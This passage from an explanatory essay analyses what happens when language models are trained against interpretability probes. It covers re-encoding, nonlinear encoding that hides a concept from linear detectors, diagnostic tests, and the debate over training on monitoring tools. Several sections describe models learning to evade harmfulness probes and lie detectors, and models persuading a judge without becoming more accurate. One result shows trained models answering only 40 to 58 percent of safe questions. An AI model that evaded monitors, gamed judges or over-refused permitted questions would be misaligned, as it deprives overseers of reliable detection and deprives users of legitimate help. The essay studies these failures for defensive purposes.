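Here v is the background direction, z is the activation and s is the classifier's output. The first factor measures how strongly the output responds to a change along v, and the second measures how far the activation extends along v. The penalty is zero if either factor is zero, so training can eliminate it by making the output insensitive to the background or by removing the background from the activations. When v was updated regularly, training removed the background from the activations. The average activations for land and water images of each bird type merged, and even a new nonlinear probe could not detect the background. Penalising the first factor alone changed only what the classifier used, and the original direction still detected the background with an AUROC near 1.0.

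The penalties that gave the most accurate classifiers were among those that made the background unreadable, so a failure at level 3 can occur even when behaviour has really improved.

**Nonlinear encoding.** The researchers also applied LEACE at the network's ninth block. LEACE removes linearly readable information by making the average activations of the two classes equal. Afterwards, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe had 0.59, both close to guessing, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98.

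As a simplified example, suppose that two numbers in the activation, a and b, have the same sign for every land image and opposite signs for every water image, and that each is positive half the time. Both numbers then average zero in both classes, and no straight line separates the classes. The product ab does separate them, because it is positive for land and negative for water. In DINOv2, the two classes likewise had equal means but different patterns of correlation. Later layers can compute approximate products, and both linear detectors worked again within two blocks. A probe at another layer would therefore also have found the background.

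The LEACE experiment shows that a network can still use a concept that a linear detector cannot find. It does not show that training against a probe usually has this effect, because LEACE erases the concept deliberately, and the ordinary penalties at the same block left the original direction's AUROC between 0.98 and 1.0.

### Why a fixed reader goes stale

Fel and colleagues explain re-encoding with a two-layer linear model. Its input x contains useful features and one unwanted feature u. The first layer computes z = Wx. A projection P then removes the directions that encoded u when the intervention began, and the output is wᵀPz. P stays fixed as training continues.

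Let W_u be the column of W that carries u into the activation, and let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which for squared loss is the prediction error. Training then changes the column at the rate

dW_u/dt = −(Pw) × average of (δu)

The vector Pw lies in the space that the projection keeps. The old encoding of u therefore receives no update, and any new encoding grows in directions that a reader fitted to the old one doesn't cover. The right-hand side doesn't depend on W_u, so growth begins immediately, even if the projection removed u completely. Growth requires only that the model's errors correlate with u, which they do as soon as the projection removes a feature that helped the model predict.

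A short calculation shows how fast training can restore a feature's weight after a projection removes it. Suppose u is independent of the other features and has a variance of 1, and the best predictor gives it a weight of β. Immediately after the projection, the average of δu is −β. One training step of size η then restores η‖Pw‖²β of the weight. If η is 0.01 and Pw has length 1, the first step restores 1% of the lost weight. If w stays fixed, half of the weight is back after about 69 steps. A probe that reads only the old direction would not detect this recovery.

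The formula can't predict how fast a language model's probe will fail, because a projection corresponds to an extremely strong penalty and real networks aren't linear. But it does indicate that if the errors don't correlate with the unwanted feature, the rate is zero and nothing drives the model to rebuild that feature. A gap is therefore more likely to come from moved representations when the rest of the reward still favours the behaviour that the probe penalises.

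In a small nonlinear network, updating the reader often hid the unwanted feature from linear probes without removing it. When Fel and colleagues updated the projection every 20 steps or more, the feature returned in a linear form, and a linear probe explained at least 90% of its variation. When they updated it every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4%, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The model was still using the feature, since its accuracy after a fresh erasure was 0.80, and a model that ignored the feature could reach at most 0.652.

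These results come from one run per update interval and haven't carried over to language models so far. When researchers refitted a harmfulness probe after every update of a language model, a new linear probe still reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 after 50 updates.

### Reading the results together

The table below gives the most likely explanation for each pattern. The two probe columns refer to AUROC on labelled outputs from the trained model, and the identical-text column compares the original probe's scores when the two models read the same text.

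| Gap | Original probe | Refitted probe | Identical text | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | as accurate as before | no better | same scores | ordinary regression or judge error |
| Large | less accurate | linear refit works | same scores | text that suits the probe, often through a correlate |
| Large | less accurate | linear refit works | different scores | re-encoding |
| Large | less accurate | only a nonlinear refit works | different scores | nonlinear encoding |
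| Large | less accurate | every refit at that layer fails | different scores | erasure at that layer, while other layers still support the behaviour |
| Large | as accurate as before | no better | all scores shifted alike | a uniform shift, which makes the old threshold wrong |
| Small | less accurate | linear refit works | different scores | better behaviour, but the original detector needs replacing |
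| Small | as accurate as before | no better | same scores | better behaviour, unless the probe and the judge share errors |

The developer can use human labels to tell regression from judge error. Telling the second row from the third requires the identical-text test, and the two causes need different remedies. Scoring the text with the frozen base model prevents re-encoding from affecting the reward. If the model is instead writing text that suits the probe, the developer needs new labelled examples or a different probe.

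Yeung and Ramaswamy's arithmetic runs probably belong in the second row, because features of the text stopped indicating correct answers. They didn't run the identical-text test, so some re-encoding is also possible. The number-puzzle runs in which gradients passed through the probe belong in the seventh row, because the model stopped cheating but the original detector performed close to chance.

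A gap can also have several causes. In the invented example, moved activations caused two thirds of the gap and text caused the rest, so no single row fully describes it. The rows also apply only if the developer fitted the new probes on enough varied data. If a refit fails, the developer should first check whether the same kind of probe, fitted to the same number of examples, works on the starting model.

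### What a small gap leaves open

A small gap means that the probe and the judge show similar improvements, but both can be wrong if they miss the same bad answers. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are bad in a way that both detect, and another 10% are bad in a way that both miss. Training reduces the first kind to 10% of answers, but the second grows to 25% because it scores well. The rate of bad answers that the probe and the judge detect has fallen from 30% to 10%, so the gap is zero and the model appears to have improved by 20 points. Human labels would show that the true rate fell only from 40% to 35%.

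An average can also hide errors that cancel. If there are equal numbers of medical and legal questions, and the probe overstates the improvement by 20 points on the medical ones and understates it by 20 on the legal ones, the overall gap is zero. A developer who plans to rely on the probe in one field should report the gap for that field.

Agreement between the probe and the independent judgement on one behaviour also does not show that the model is still useful. After long training on the frozen-base harmfulness reward, Fel and colleagues' Mistral and Llama models had harmfulness scores of 0.01, and the original probe's AUROC was about 0.85 on both. But the two models answered only 40% and 58% of safe questions.

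A small gap may not stay small if the model is optimised further. In the first arithmetic run, the gap was 10 points at step 20 and 79 points by the end.

### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Developers hope to use probes, among other tools, to detect whether a model is deceiving them, so some researchers regard a gap as a sign that the developer should never have trained on the probe. Zvi Mowshowitz argued this in 2025, calling such training "the Most Forbidden Technique". He said developers should train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the tools they use to inspect that method, because the model would learn to defeat the tools and the developer would lose the means of detecting misbehaviour.

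Eliezer Yudkowsky had similarly argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts, but also favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Steven Byrnes quotes both warnings in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agrees with them for ordinary language-model training, but argues that other designs deserve study.

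Training a model against a probe can ruin the probe, but it doesn't always. Training with gradients through a probe made the original harmfulness detector worse than guessing, and models evaded Cundy and Gleave's weaker lie detectors. However, Prasad and colleagues' reward probes still worked after training, and Wong and colleagues' probe penalty prevented cheating.

Training only on outputs isn't a safe alternative either. Zhou's models learned to convince a judge that read only their answers, without becoming more accurate. Mowshowitz could reply, with some justification, that such a failure leaves the internal tools for finding it intact. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning can also make a probe fitted before training unreliable, so a developer who never trains on a probe still has to check that it works on the finished model.

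Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed a narrower rule, which allows developers to train on some measures of alignment if they keep others, and anything remotely similar to them, out of training. This follows from what makes a judgement independent, but it is hard to decide what counts as similar. In the Mistral run, probes at many layers deteriorated together, so a probe at another layer may not be a separate measure. Text judges can also share weaknesses, as Zhou's did.

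Held-out measures can also enter training by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concerns the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Redwood warns that developers can accidentally put optimisation pressure on many properties they meant to hold out, and that their evaluations may then badly mislead them. Fel and colleagues point out that developers are also, in effect, optimising against a monitor when they adjust rewards or settings after seeing its results. To follow Kokotajlo's rule, a developer would need to record every decision that the held-out measure influenced.

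Byrnes bases his defence of conditional use on the human brain. He suggests that people feel a reward when they believe a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must read the content of a belief and turn it into a reward. He argues that producing rewards this way doesn't make the reading unreliable, because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. The reward updates desires, while prediction errors update beliefs, so no learning signal directly changes a belief to alter how the reward system reads it.

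Byrnes acknowledges that language models have no such separation, because the same weights do both jobs. The closest equivalent in the probe experiments is frozen-base scoring. As his argument predicts, the original probe usually kept working under it, but long runs still produced useless answers with excellent scores. Byrnes similarly qualified his own proposal, noting that if the system happens to find a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the detector, the reward will still make it repeat that plan.

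By August 2026, other defenders of conditional use had given more specific reasons for it. They pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learning uses a detached score, so any evasion has to come mainly through the text. They also cited Taufeeque and colleagues, who found in four models that stronger KL and probe penalties made honest behaviour more likely without reducing the share of problems solved. Conditional use also requires that honest behaviour be easy to find. Gupta and Jenner's set-up had no honest way to earn a high reward, which may explain why evasion was so successful there.

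The arithmetic runs are the hardest to reconcile with this view, because training collapsed even though the score was detached. The last condition would explain the failure if the task was too hard for such a small model, but it is little use to a developer if it can only be checked after training fails. The control run that uses a judge's score as the reward could test the condition in advance, though training against the probe might still miss an honest route that the control run finds.

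Part of the disagreement is about how a developer uses the score. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* describes the choice as a tradeoff between making a model more aligned by x and making it appear more aligned by a larger amount, y. If an independent judgement supplies x and the probe supplies y, the gap is y − x. In the worked example, x is 0.12 and y is 0.30. A developer who uses the judged rate to decide whether to release the model gets the 0.12 improvement and isn't misled by the gap. One who relies on the probe will think the model misbehaves in 10% of cases when the judge's figure is 28%, and could be worse off than with an accurate probe and a model that wasn't trained against it.
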